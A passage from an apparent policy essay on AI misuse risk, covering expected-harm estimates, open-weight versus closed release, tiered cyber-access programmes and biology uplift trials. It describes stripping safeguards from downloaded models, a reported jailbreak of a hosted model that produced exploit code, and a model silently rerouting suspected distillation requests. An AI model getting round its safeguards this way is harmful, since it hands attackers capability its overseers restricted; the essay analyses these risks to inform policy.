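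If Δ*p* is zero, the model adds no expected harm, however many murderous users there are and however terrible their plans, and restricting it prevents nothing. Few people on either side deny that would-be attackers and deadly pathogens exist with or without the model. The dispute is therefore about Δ*p*, and specifically about whether an attacker can get anything from the model that he couldn't get from a textbook, a search engine or another model.

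The formula gives the harm the model adds, but a restriction prevents only part of that harm. If a filter stops half of the attacks in the example, it saves 5,000 lives on average. That benefit has to outweigh what legitimate users lose, which may also include lives. If the filter also removed a 1 percent chance that the model would help someone prevent a million deaths, it would do more harm than good.

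These estimates are fragile because they depend on small probabilities. Nobody can tell by intuition whether Δ*p* is one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand, but expected deaths are 10,000 in the first case and 100 in the second. Errors also multiply. If *m*, Δ*p* and *H* could each be ten times too high or too low, the true figure behind an estimate of 10,000 deaths could be anywhere from 10 to 10 million.

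Researchers run trials to estimate Δ*p*, but detecting an effect this small would take an enormous trial. Even if no participant succeeded, the trial would need about 3,000 people to rule out a success rate of one in a thousand with 95 percent confidence. Participants also can't attempt an actual attack, so researchers have to measure something easier and guess how it relates to one.

An average Δ*p* can also hide large differences between attackers. Nine of the ten people in the example might be too incompetent for any model to help, while the tenth is a trained microbiologist whose chance rises by a full percentage point. The average is still one in a thousand, but a safeguard designed to stop beginners would be useless. Zhang complains that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated, and suggests that before testing a model they specify the attacker's technical skill,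 prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

Miller and Selgelid similarly warned against overconfidence in probability estimates in biology, and doubted that anyone could realistically have predicted the mousepox result. If *H* is large enough, almost any technology can look unacceptable, even when Δ*p* is little more than a guess. But treating Δ*p* as zero is also a guess, and a developer who publishes weights is relying on it.

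### Responsibility for what other people do

Hartford holds users responsible for what they do with a model. In *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, Douglas (2014) considers a similar defence of scientists and compares them with companies that sell weapons or chemicals. A company that sells cleaning products may know that some customers use them to make illegal drugs. Most people think it should consider this when deciding what to sell and to whom. Douglas accepts that the company's duty may be weaker because it neither intends nor directly causes the misuse, but he does not think the duty disappears.

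Blaming the developer doesn't require blaming the attacker any less. If a shopkeeper sells a gun to a man who has just threatened to kill his wife, the man is fully responsible for the murder, and the shopkeeper has still done something terrible.

Developers might appeal to the *doctrine of double effect*. As *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments on pathogens, describes it, an act with both good and bad effects may be permissible if it isn't wrong in itself, the person doing it doesn't intend the bad effect, the good effect doesn't come about through the bad one, and the good outweighs the bad. Publishing a useful model easily meets the conditions about intention. But the developer still has to show that the good outweighs the bad, which requires estimating the expected harm.

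Developers could also argue that their job is to build models and the government's job is to prevent misuse. Lawyers work under a similar division of labour, in which each side argues for its own client and the court is responsible for justice. Douglas finds this the most promising defence, but it fails if regulators don't do their job. According to Zhang, governments have mostly required developers to be open about weapons and hacking risks, and have seldom told them which safeguards to use. Douglas adds that even under good regulation, scientists should make at least a quick check when there is a clear risk of severe misuse. This would add little work for a company that already spends months testing a model.

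The duty has limits. The maker of a word processor knows that somebody will use it to write a ransom note, but the program barely helps the kidnapper and the harm would occur anyway. A developer's responsibility is much greater when its own tests show that a model can guide a beginner through a dangerous procedure. Legal liability is a separate matter because, as Miller and Selgelid point out, the law need not forbid everything unethical.

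### "If we do not release it, someone else will"

A developer may accept all of this and still see no point in holding back. If a rival is going to publish an equally capable model next month, an attacker can wait and use that one, and the cautious developer will have lost its customers without protecting anyone.

The objection that someone else will release such a model anyway is strongest when someone already has. Δ*p* is then close to zero, and anyone can check the claim by testing the other model. Until then, the objection rests on a prediction, usually made by a company that wants to release its own model. The prediction comes true if every developer acts on it.

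Delaying a model's release can be useful even if someone else will eventually release it. Douglas gives the example of researchers who had made a strain of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, they and others in the field agreed to pause such work for 60 days. The pause lasted a year, although any of them could have broken it. Douglas thinks delays of months or years could be long enough to develop new rules or defences. He also suggests that small delays can add up, since later discoveries build on earlier ones.

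Zhang cites estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. That delay gives people a long time to fix software, which is why Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. The same delay probably provides less safety in biology than in hacking, because it leaves little time to develop, test and distribute a vaccine.

**Complicity.** Douglas argues that people have a reason not to join a group that collectively does wrong, even if their own contribution makes no difference. Many people try to reduce their carbon emissions for this reason, although one person's emissions hardly affect the climate. By the same reasoning, a developer shouldn't help arm attackers just because others would do it anyway. This argument won't persuade someone who cares only about consequences, since the attack happens either way. Careful developers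 who withdraw could even make things worse by leaving the market to careless ones.

Each release also makes the next one easier to defend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a large one, even if each seems acceptable. Suppose ten developers each publish a model that raises an attacker's chance of success by one in ten thousand over what was available before. Each can truthfully report that its own model adds little, but together they have raised the chance by one in a thousand, the same increase that led to 10,000 expected deaths in the example above.

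The flu researchers showed that restraint can also set a precedent, but they were a small group in a specialised field. AI developers compete for customers across rival countries, and a pause on publishing a dangerous model would fail as soon as one developer published such a model.

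## The case for open weights

Many people who want developers to publish weights don't oppose filters. They know that anyone who downloads a model can remove its filter, but they think publishing the weights still does more good than harm. They also see a danger in withholding weights, because a handful of companies would then hold every capable model.

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who co-founded Google Brain and Coursera, takes this position in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026). He writes that guardrails "do have a place", since a model should refuse to give detailed directions for hurting someone or to help with a clearly criminal act. But he would emphasize responsible use more than making models safe, and he compares models to hammers, as Hartford compares them to knives. Ng wrote this in July 2026, just after a hosted model had refused to help Hugging Face investigate a break-in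 and the company had used an open-weight model instead.

Refusals are worth including in a model with open weights because they stop some people, even though they can be removed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. Someone who asks a downloaded model about suicide in a moment of distress will probably get a refusal, while someone who has planned an attack for months will get around it. Even the person in distress is less protected than it seems, because other people share copies without the filter.

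Tse and colleagues accept stricter limits than Ng mentions. They propose that developers sort models into three zones according to what someone could get each model to do after removing its safeguards. Developers would publish green models in full, release yellow ones in stages or to vetted users, and hold back red ones. Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3 in this way. Vetted security partners tested the model first, other users then got access through Z.ai's own service, and the company published the weights last. Under this version of the case for open weights, developers publish by default but make exceptions, and they disagree with supporters of closed models mostly about how many exceptions to make.

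### Research, privacy and defence

Outside researchers can study a hosted model only by sending it requests and reading the answers. With the weights, they can examine what happens inside the model, change it and see how its behavior changes. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists research that depended on this access, including the discovery that attacks developed on open models also work on closed ones. Attackers can exploit that discovery, but it is presumably also useful to the companies behind the closed models.

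Open weights also let researchers repeat experiments. Companies regularly retire hosted models, which makes results obtained with them hard to check. Some research needs a model without a filter. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a team that simulated how people behave online, including toxic remarks that most hosted models would have suppressed.

These benefits have limits. Researchers need the training data to find out whether a model picked up a prejudice from it or made that prejudice worse, and most open-weight developers don't publish their data. Much safety research, such as the work by Turner, Soligo and colleagues on emergent misalignment, also uses small models because they are cheap to run. This research is a strong reason to publish small models but a weaker reason to publish the largest and most dangerous ones, although some behaviour may only appear in large models.

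Privacy matters most to organisations that can't send their data elsewhere. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers and keep patients' records in the building. It can also adapt the model to write medical notes or to work in a language that large companies neglect. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists private hosting and adaptation among the benefits of open weights, and adds that users pay only for computing. The hospital also keeps its model if the developer goes bankrupt, raises its prices or gets into a dispute with a government.

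Open weights may also let small organisations defend themselves more cheaply. *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (Raschka, 2026) describes a security model that Cisco built by further training an open IBM model with about a billion parameters. Cisco did not have to pay for the original training. A model of that size runs on an ordinary computer, so a school or a town council could use one without describing its weak points to an outside company.

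### Competition and concentrated power

Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early-2024 prices for rented computing. The leading models now cost hundreds of millions. Few companies can pay that, but many can afford to adapt a model someone else has trained and so compete with its developer.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks this competition also slows the race to build more powerful models. In *Kimi K3*, a July 2026 essay about Moonshot's new open-weight model, he argues that cheap open models reduce what closed labs can earn, and so what they can spend on their next models. He welcomes this because it gives society more time to deal with new capabilities. Lower earnings could also leave those labs with less to spend on safety.

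Each side accuses the other of acting from self-interest. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) relays the argument that the heads of closed labs would hardly lobby against open models unless they feared the competition. They might also lobby because they think the models are dangerous, and outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart. Developers of open models and the chipmakers who supply them have interests too. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) complains that self-interest on all sides has kept the discussion shallow.

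The worry about power goes beyond prices. In *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, shares Weidmann's worry that a few companies will decide what answers people get, and extends it to US agencies. When Anthropic released Fable 5, for example, it quietly sent some requests to a weaker model if it suspected the user was trying to train another model on the answers. Researchers objected, and two days after the release Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible. Nobody can make such a change to a model that runs on the user's own machine.

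Governments can also misuse control over access to models. Stimson notes that Washington restricted Fable and Mythos after a public clash with Anthropic over the military use of Claude, so people suspected the restriction was partly a punishment. Other countries also learned from the episode that the United States could cut off their access at will. Stimson expects some of them to turn to Chinese models instead.

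Open weights protect users against a provider that changes or withdraws a model, but they do less to spread the ability to make one. Most of the capable open-weight models come from a few Chinese companies, which could stop publishing at any time. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models will reduce the power of the few firms that supply advanced chips. The open-model effort in the United States relies on one of those firms, Nvidia, and Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, called the resignation of its chief executive a major setback for that effort. If new releases stopped, users would keep their copies, but those would soon be out of date.

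### The marginal-risk test

A model can offer these benefits and still be too dangerous to publish. Kapoor and colleagues propose a six-step test of how much risk open models add beyond that of existing technology. The test can be applied to spear phishing, in which a fraudster tailors a scam email to its recipient.

1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst specifies who the attacker is, what resources he has and how he would use the model. Here he is a small-time fraudster who writes badly. He uses an open-weight model to write hundreds of emails to office workers, each apparently from the worker's own boss.
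2. **Measure the existing risk.** Fraudsters sent such emails long before language models existed. The analyst needs to know how often the emails succeeded and how much money people lost.
3. **Examine the existing defences.** Email services filter out suspicious messages, and operating systems have protections of their own. These can catch a scam whether a person or a model wrote it.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Better grammar is not enough. The open model has to get more emails past the filters, or fool more of the people who read them, than whatever the fraudster would otherwise use. That includes hosted models, which may happily write a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice because the request looks innocent.
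5. **Ask how easily defenders could respond.** An email service could train a model to recognise the new scams, and an employer could require a phone call before any large payment.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The worry about phishing assumes, for instance, that writing the email is a hard part of the crime. If the hard part is moving the stolen money, cheaper writing changes little.

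In the formula for expected harm, steps two to four estimate Δ*p*, and step five estimates how far new defences would shrink it.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to a 2023 study of spear phishing by Hazell. Hazell described the threat clearly and partly covered existing scams and possible new defences, but did not examine whether open models help emails get past the protections people already have. The study was therefore evidence that a model can help write scam emails, but not that publishing one leads to more fraud.

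*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) assessed seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. It adds that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. Defenders of open weights sometimes treat missing evidence of added risk as evidence that there is none. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes the added risk of open models over closed ones as unclear.

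The test does not always favour publication. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open image models added considerable risk of fake sexual images of real people, and that plausible defences looked difficult. They thought open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws. That second judgement dates from February 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, so it needs redoing whenever a much stronger model appears. As its designers acknowledge, the test also leaves out the benefits of a release and unforeseen dangers, so a developer can't decide whether to publish from the test alone.

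### A baseline that moves

Step four compares a model with what attackers already have, and that baseline changes with every release. Each model in a series can therefore pass the test even if the models together greatly increase an attacker's chance of success. The ten models in the earlier example together raised it by one in a thousand.

If the original risk is *r*₀ and each release may add up to a small amount ε, the risk after *n* releases can reach *r*₀ + *n*ε, which grows without limit as *n* increases. A rule that capped the total increase over the original risk at 3ε would stop the fourth model that added the full ε.

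Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, call the fixed comparison a "pre-AI" baseline and the moving one a "post-AI" baseline. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline applied. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six large companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had policies that referred to risk relative to competitors' models. Such policies could let a company weaken its safeguards after a rival released a similar model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor has killed more passengers.

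Under these policies, an open-weight release can affect closed models too. Once a capable model without durable safeguards is public, a company can argue that its own filter no longer prevents much. In its policy, OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the other developer, but that is a low standard when the other model has no working filter. Companies may also misjudge their rivals, since they can't see all of a competitor's safeguards and struggle to evaluate even their own models.

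A fixed baseline, by contrast, can lead a developer to withhold a model that adds nothing to what attackers already have. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body of large developers), acknowledges both this problem and the "risk creep" that a moving baseline allows, but leaves open which baseline to use.

Developers could reasonably use both a moving and a fixed baseline. The moving baseline shows whether withholding a model would prevent harm. The fixed one shows how much total risk has grown, and so whether society needs better defences or a common limit on releases. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. No developer can do that alone, because the total depends on everyone's releases.

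### Lambert on Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws. Critics of open weights feared that somebody would publish the weights of an equally capable model before the world had repaired its software. Lambert replied that month in Interconnects with *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*.

He pointed out that people had raised similar alarms about GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and that both alarms had passed. He also estimated that a capability takes 6 to 18 months to get from a closed lab to an open model, and called this delay "a total blessing" because it leaves time to watch the strongest systems before everyone has them.

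Lambert's other main point was that computing costs would limit who could run an open Mythos. The largest open models then had about a trillion parameters, and he guessed that Mythos might have around eight trillion. Running a model that size would take about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips and cost about $10,000 a day. Far fewer people could afford this than could download the file, so he expected an open Mythos to strengthen the best attackers without "handing a nuke to every teenager".

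He admitted that he did not know how much specialist knowledge had gone into Mythos or how vulnerable the world's software was. He found this case harder than the earlier alarms because the danger was less hypothetical, and he conceded that hacking might turn out to be a "red line" that makes publishing a sufficiently capable model morally grey.

The delay soon shrank. On July 27 Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Lambert now put the general gap at three to five months. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found K3 significantly weaker than the newest leading models at hacking. Lambert's forecast of a delay therefore held up better for hacking, the skill people feared most, than for general ability.

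The cost of computing remains a barrier, but a lower one than it sounds. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the K3 weights take up 1.56 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill about 20 chips. At roughly $100 per chip per day, the rate implied by Lambert's estimate, those chips would cost about $2,000 a day. A teenager with a laptop couldn't afford that, but a ransomware gang that expects a large payment could, and so could any government. An attacker also doesn't need his own chips if a company rents out an unfiltered version, although that company could then watch what he does.

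Lambert still thought in July that publishing Mythos would have done relatively minor damage. But he also wrote that publishing a model alone at the frontier "poses serious risks", and he wanted closed models to stay several months ahead as a buffer. His case for openness therefore depends on other developers keeping their best models closed for a while. It also weakens as open models improve, because a model that catches up with the frontier leaves defenders less time, even though it is more useful.

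### Whether defenders act first

Much depends on how defenders use those months. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) quotes a UK AISI warning that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before today's best hacking abilities become available without the same safeguards. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for an open-weight developer, make a similar point. They think open weights reduce risk only if defences improve and spread faster than attackers gain new abilities.

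Publishing a model gives attackers and defenders the same tool on the same day, but an attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to deal with all of them. A small hospital might use an open model to find forty flaws in its systems in an afternoon and then wait months for its suppliers to fix them. During those months, an attacker with the same model can find the same flaws.

Stimson agrees with people who want to restrict models that repair is the bottleneck, but argues that restriction uses up money and attention that should go into faster repairs. It also criticises the Trump administration's proposal to cut $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. Because it expects similar models to arrive anyway, it would rather spend on defences that work against all of them.

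However, restricting access to a model can also give organisations time to make repairs. Anthropic did this by giving Mythos to selected organisations first, and Stimson concedes that this may have been the right choice for a first model of its kind. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 applied the same idea to a model whose weights it meant to publish. The weakness of both approaches is that somebody has to choose who gets early access. Lambert objects to relying on one private company to judge the security of the world's infrastructure, and thinks strong open models help outsiders check the company's claims.

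The argument that openness helps defenders is much weaker in biology, because developing a vaccine takes far longer than fixing software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. A developer could therefore, without contradiction, publish a model that is good at finding software flaws, after giving defenders a head start, and refuse to publish one that is equally good at designing viruses.

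## The case for different filters for different users

A developer can give defenders a head start only if it can tell them apart from everyone else. *Tiered access* is an attempt to do this. The public gets a model with the full filter, while people who have shown who they are and what they do get the same model, or a closely related one, with a looser filter.

As the ransomware example shows, a filter that checks only text can't distinguish a defender from a criminal who uses the same words. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) therefore argues that risk depends on the user and the evidence that the user is trustworthy, as well as on the model. Most countries apply this principle to morphine, and Mill's register of poison buyers followed a similar one.

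Vetting reduces the number of malicious users, but each one who gets through receives more help. Suppose ten criminals use the public version, and its filter removes nine-tenths of the help the model could give them. One equally capable criminal who gets into the unfiltered tier then adds as much expected harm as all ten. Tiered access therefore needs either very good vetting or large benefits for the legitimate users it admits.

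### From application to withdrawal

Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program in October 2026, and its help pages describe the verification process. Suppose a five-person company does penetration testing, breaking into clients' networks with their permission to find weak spots. An administrator submits the company's legal name, address and registration number, then proves their own identity with a document such as a passport, and possibly a live selfie. Persona, an outside verification company, holds these images, and Anthropic can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal.

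The company wants Red Team Access, the middle of Anthropic's three tiers. If it has no recognised accreditation or similar proof, the company must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with offensive security certificates, and supply recent evidence of its work, such as a redacted test report. It must also confirm that it runs background checks and uses phishing-resistant logins. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, though high demand has slowed reviews.

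An approved organisation can give up to 75 people access to a model that helps develop exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. Our company needs a second approval before it can use the model on work for clients. Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier, Defense Access, which covers tasks such as malware analysis and has a target of two days. The highest tier, Specialized Access, is for teams of up to 25 that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and the US government helps review each application.

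Some of the filter stays on in every tier. Anthropic still prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. It normally keeps records of members' activity to look for misuse, but some organisations have an exemption for internal work. If it sees activity that breaks its rules, it can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion".

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares how three tiers of access handle a request for a demonstration attack on a publicly known flaw. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a program that checks for outdated software. The version for verified defenders writes the demonstration but won't run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, builds a tool for live targets and tries it on a test server. OpenAI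 trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

### How three developers have used tiers

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* that it would withhold Claude Mythos Preview from the public and give it first, by invitation, to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

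On June 9, Anthropic released one model in two versions: Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity filters lifted, for Glasswing members. Anthropic said that fewer than 5 percent of Fable 5 sessions triggered a switch to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. It also planned a version for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry filters but keep the hacking filters, since biologists have no more need for help with hacking than other users. A Life Sciences Verification Program followed with Mythos 5.1, according to Liu in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*.

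In August, Anthropic started offering Mythos's results to people who couldn't use the model itself. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that users who can steer the model directly pose the most risk. A business customer can have Mythos 5 scan its own code and get a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but can't ask it to write an attack. Since October 6, security workers have been able to apply for Mythos through the three-tier programme, and Glasswing members are moving to its highest tier.

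OpenAI relied on applications from the start. It introduced its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 and offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security companies and researchers in April. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams to the programme as a whole. OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised clear criteria and more automated checks.

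GPT-5.6-Cyber followed in August. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had just delayed another model, Astra, because it reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. OpenAI now has two tiers for defenders. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with looser filters, and Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber. According to The Hacker News (2026), GPT-5.6-Cyber has found three critical flaws in a popular database and, in the core of a widely used operating system, more than 400 that could give an attacker greater control of a computer.

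Z.ai could set different filters for different users only until it published the weights of GLM-5.3. Its staged release delayed publication by two weeks. By the end of August, a Palo Alto startup was offering its own less filtered version of the model.

### What the head start produced

Anthropic's progress report of May 22, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), says the company and its roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. The report does not give the total number of the 10,000 flaws that the partners had fixed.

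Anthropic keeps a separate count of the flaws it finds in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Repairs have been slow. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes figures showing that by May 22 the company had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities to maintainers and knew of 97 repairs. By November 2, it had reported 5,087 flaws and counted 629 repairs, about one in eight (Anthropic, 2026). Even a repaired program stays vulnerable on every computer whose owner hasn't installed the update.

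Some of the shortfall is due to how the count works. Maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, so many reports are recent, and some repairs are not announced. But maintainers also told Anthropic they were overwhelmed, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. In June, Anthropic said it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the repairs installed.

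Critics doubt some of the findings too. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that severe. Anthropic also claimed 421 repairs in its summary, but Garrity found 202 in its detailed ledger. He works for a company that sells information about software flaws, but he used Anthropic's own data and still considers AI very useful for finding bugs. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and objects that Anthropic withholds the details needed to check its claims.

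The results so far show a much larger benefit for organisations that can repair their own code than for software that depends on volunteers. Customers using Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the speed to these companies fixing their own code. If that is right, having staff to make repairs may matter more than access to the least filtered model.

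### The June 2026 suspension

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to stop foreigners from using either. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter covered everyone outside the United States and foreign nationals inside it. That included Anthropic's foreign employees. The company cut off all customers to comply. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

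The reported trigger was the jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found. According to RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, the jailbreak reportedly opened up Mythos 5 in a way that threatened national security, and the White House worried about China getting access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a much smaller problem, saying that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic later acknowledged that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

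Fable and Mythos are the same model, which makes the two accounts easier to reconcile. Anyone who fully bypassed Fable's cybersecurity filter would have roughly what Anthropic gives its vetted partners, so even a small gap in the filter can look alarming to outsiders.

Anthropic obeyed the order but objected that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It also complained that the letter contained no details of the government's concern. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the government follows a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

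The suspension also affected defenders. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports frustration across the security industry. Vetted organisations lost access to Mythos even though, according to Anthropic, the jailbreak involved the filter on Fable, which they didn't need.

The government restored Mythos to a set of American organisations on June 26, four days before it lifted the controls. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic added a new classifier and promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards for testing, and to tell it about significant jailbreaks. At that point, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos to foreign partners.

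### Whom vetting lets in

A criminal can get access to a less filtered model by forging a company's papers or stealing an approved employee's login. Anthropic and OpenAI both require stronger account security from users of their least filtered models, and Anthropic makes members replace their access keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works. VKTR, a technology news site, ran a headline that an unauthorised group had reportedly gained access to Anthropic's "most dangerous AI" days after its launch. A headline is thin evidence, but criminals have an obvious reason to steal access to a model that can break into other people's systems.

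Logging can catch an impostor who has passed the provider's vetting. If a customer approved as a hospital security team keeps probing a foreign bank, anyone who reads the logs will notice. This safeguard is weaker when the provider keeps no records or can't identify the user. OpenAI warns that it may limit its permissive models in such cases, particularly when customers use them through another company's platform.

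Insiders are harder to stop because their credentials are real. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. He died before any trial, but if the FBI was right, the attacker would have passed an identity check. Limiting the number of users helps a little, since a security team of 25 contains fewer potential traitors than a company of 10,000. In hacking, a provider may also be able to use logs to cut off an insider partway through an attack. Logs would help less with biology if the insider needed only one good answer before starting work in the laboratory.

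### Whom it keeps out

Restricting a model to approved users can leave out small defenders. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview. By June the company had extended access to more than 200 companies and governments, but a large bank presumably finds lobbying easier than a rural water company does. Anthropic also launched a programme for state, local and tribal governments, but StateScoop reports that its credits cover publicly available models, not Mythos.

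Access has widened since then. Independent researchers and volunteers who maintain open-source software can now apply for Defense Access, though they need a paid account. Both companies also reach small organisations through security products those organisations already use. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes a programme that lets approved vendors build a version of GPT-5.5 with looser filters into the services they sell. A school with no security staff probably gains more from such a service than from direct access to a model that its employees don't have time to learn.

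Defenders also benefit from what Glasswing partners find. Partners at first had to keep their findings within their own organisations, but Anthropic later allowed them to warn other security teams, regulators and open-source maintainers, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. A water company that gets a warning in time is safer even if it has no access to Mythos.

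This still leaves private companies deciding who counts as a legitimate defender. Published criteria are better than invitations because a rejected applicant can see what was missing and, in Anthropic's programme, reapply after seven days. But the developer writes the criteria and judges the evidence, and it may also sell security products that compete with the applicant's. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to this kind of work. Such a body could reduce the conflict of interest, but judging by the June order, a government could still override its decisions overnight.

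### How long a head start lasts

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April, only about two weeks after Anthropic announced Glasswing. Testing soon suggested that the model was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). Defenders kept a head start because the public version of GPT-5.5 had a filter, but that head start now depended on both companies' filters.

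An equally capable open-weight model would permanently end the head start that tiered access provides, and legitimate testers could use it without proving their identity. Tiered access would then protect only the capabilities found solely in the newest hosted models.

Lambert estimated in July that the lag was three to five months, though it may be longer for hacking. That is about as long as the usual 90-day disclosure period plus time to install updates. It may be enough for a company that repairs its own software quickly, but not for most of the open-source flaws Anthropic has reported, because seven in eight still had no known repair seven months after Glasswing began. Z.ai's delay was much shorter. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch, so even if Z.ai's partners had found a flaw within the first hour of testing GLM-5.3, a typical repair would have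 been ready on about the day the weights came out.

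## How much an unfiltered model adds to biological and chemical threats

A head start protects people less in biology than in software, so it matters more whether an unfiltered model would help anyone cause an outbreak. That help is Δ*p* in the expected-harm formula, and researchers have to estimate it without anyone attempting an attack.

### Three ways to measure uplift

In a *randomised trial*, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model. Both groups usually have internet search. If the groups are large enough, a clear difference in their results probably comes from the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers always state which AI system they tested, on whom, for what outcome and against what alternative. These details matter because a trial in which students write better plans with a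 model provides little evidence about virologists, or about what happens when somebody tries to carry out a plan.

*Tests against experts* are cheaper. A developer gives a model and human specialists the same questions, or has specialists work with the model and rate its help. On one widely used test of practical problems in virology laboratories, experts average about 22 percent, while Anthropic reports 58 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026. The score shows that the model knows a lot of virology, but not whether a beginner would know what to ask it, notice a wrong answer, or be able to do the physical lab work.

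In *worst-case fine-tuning*, a developer trains its own model to be as dangerous as possible before deciding whether to publish the weights. The developer uses this method to estimate the most an attacker could get out of the model. It can't show what a person would manage to do with the model, because no attacker takes part.

### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on hands-on work comes from a trial by the research group Active Site, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions and were trained only in safety and how to use language models. Seventy-seven participants, chosen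 at random, got the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

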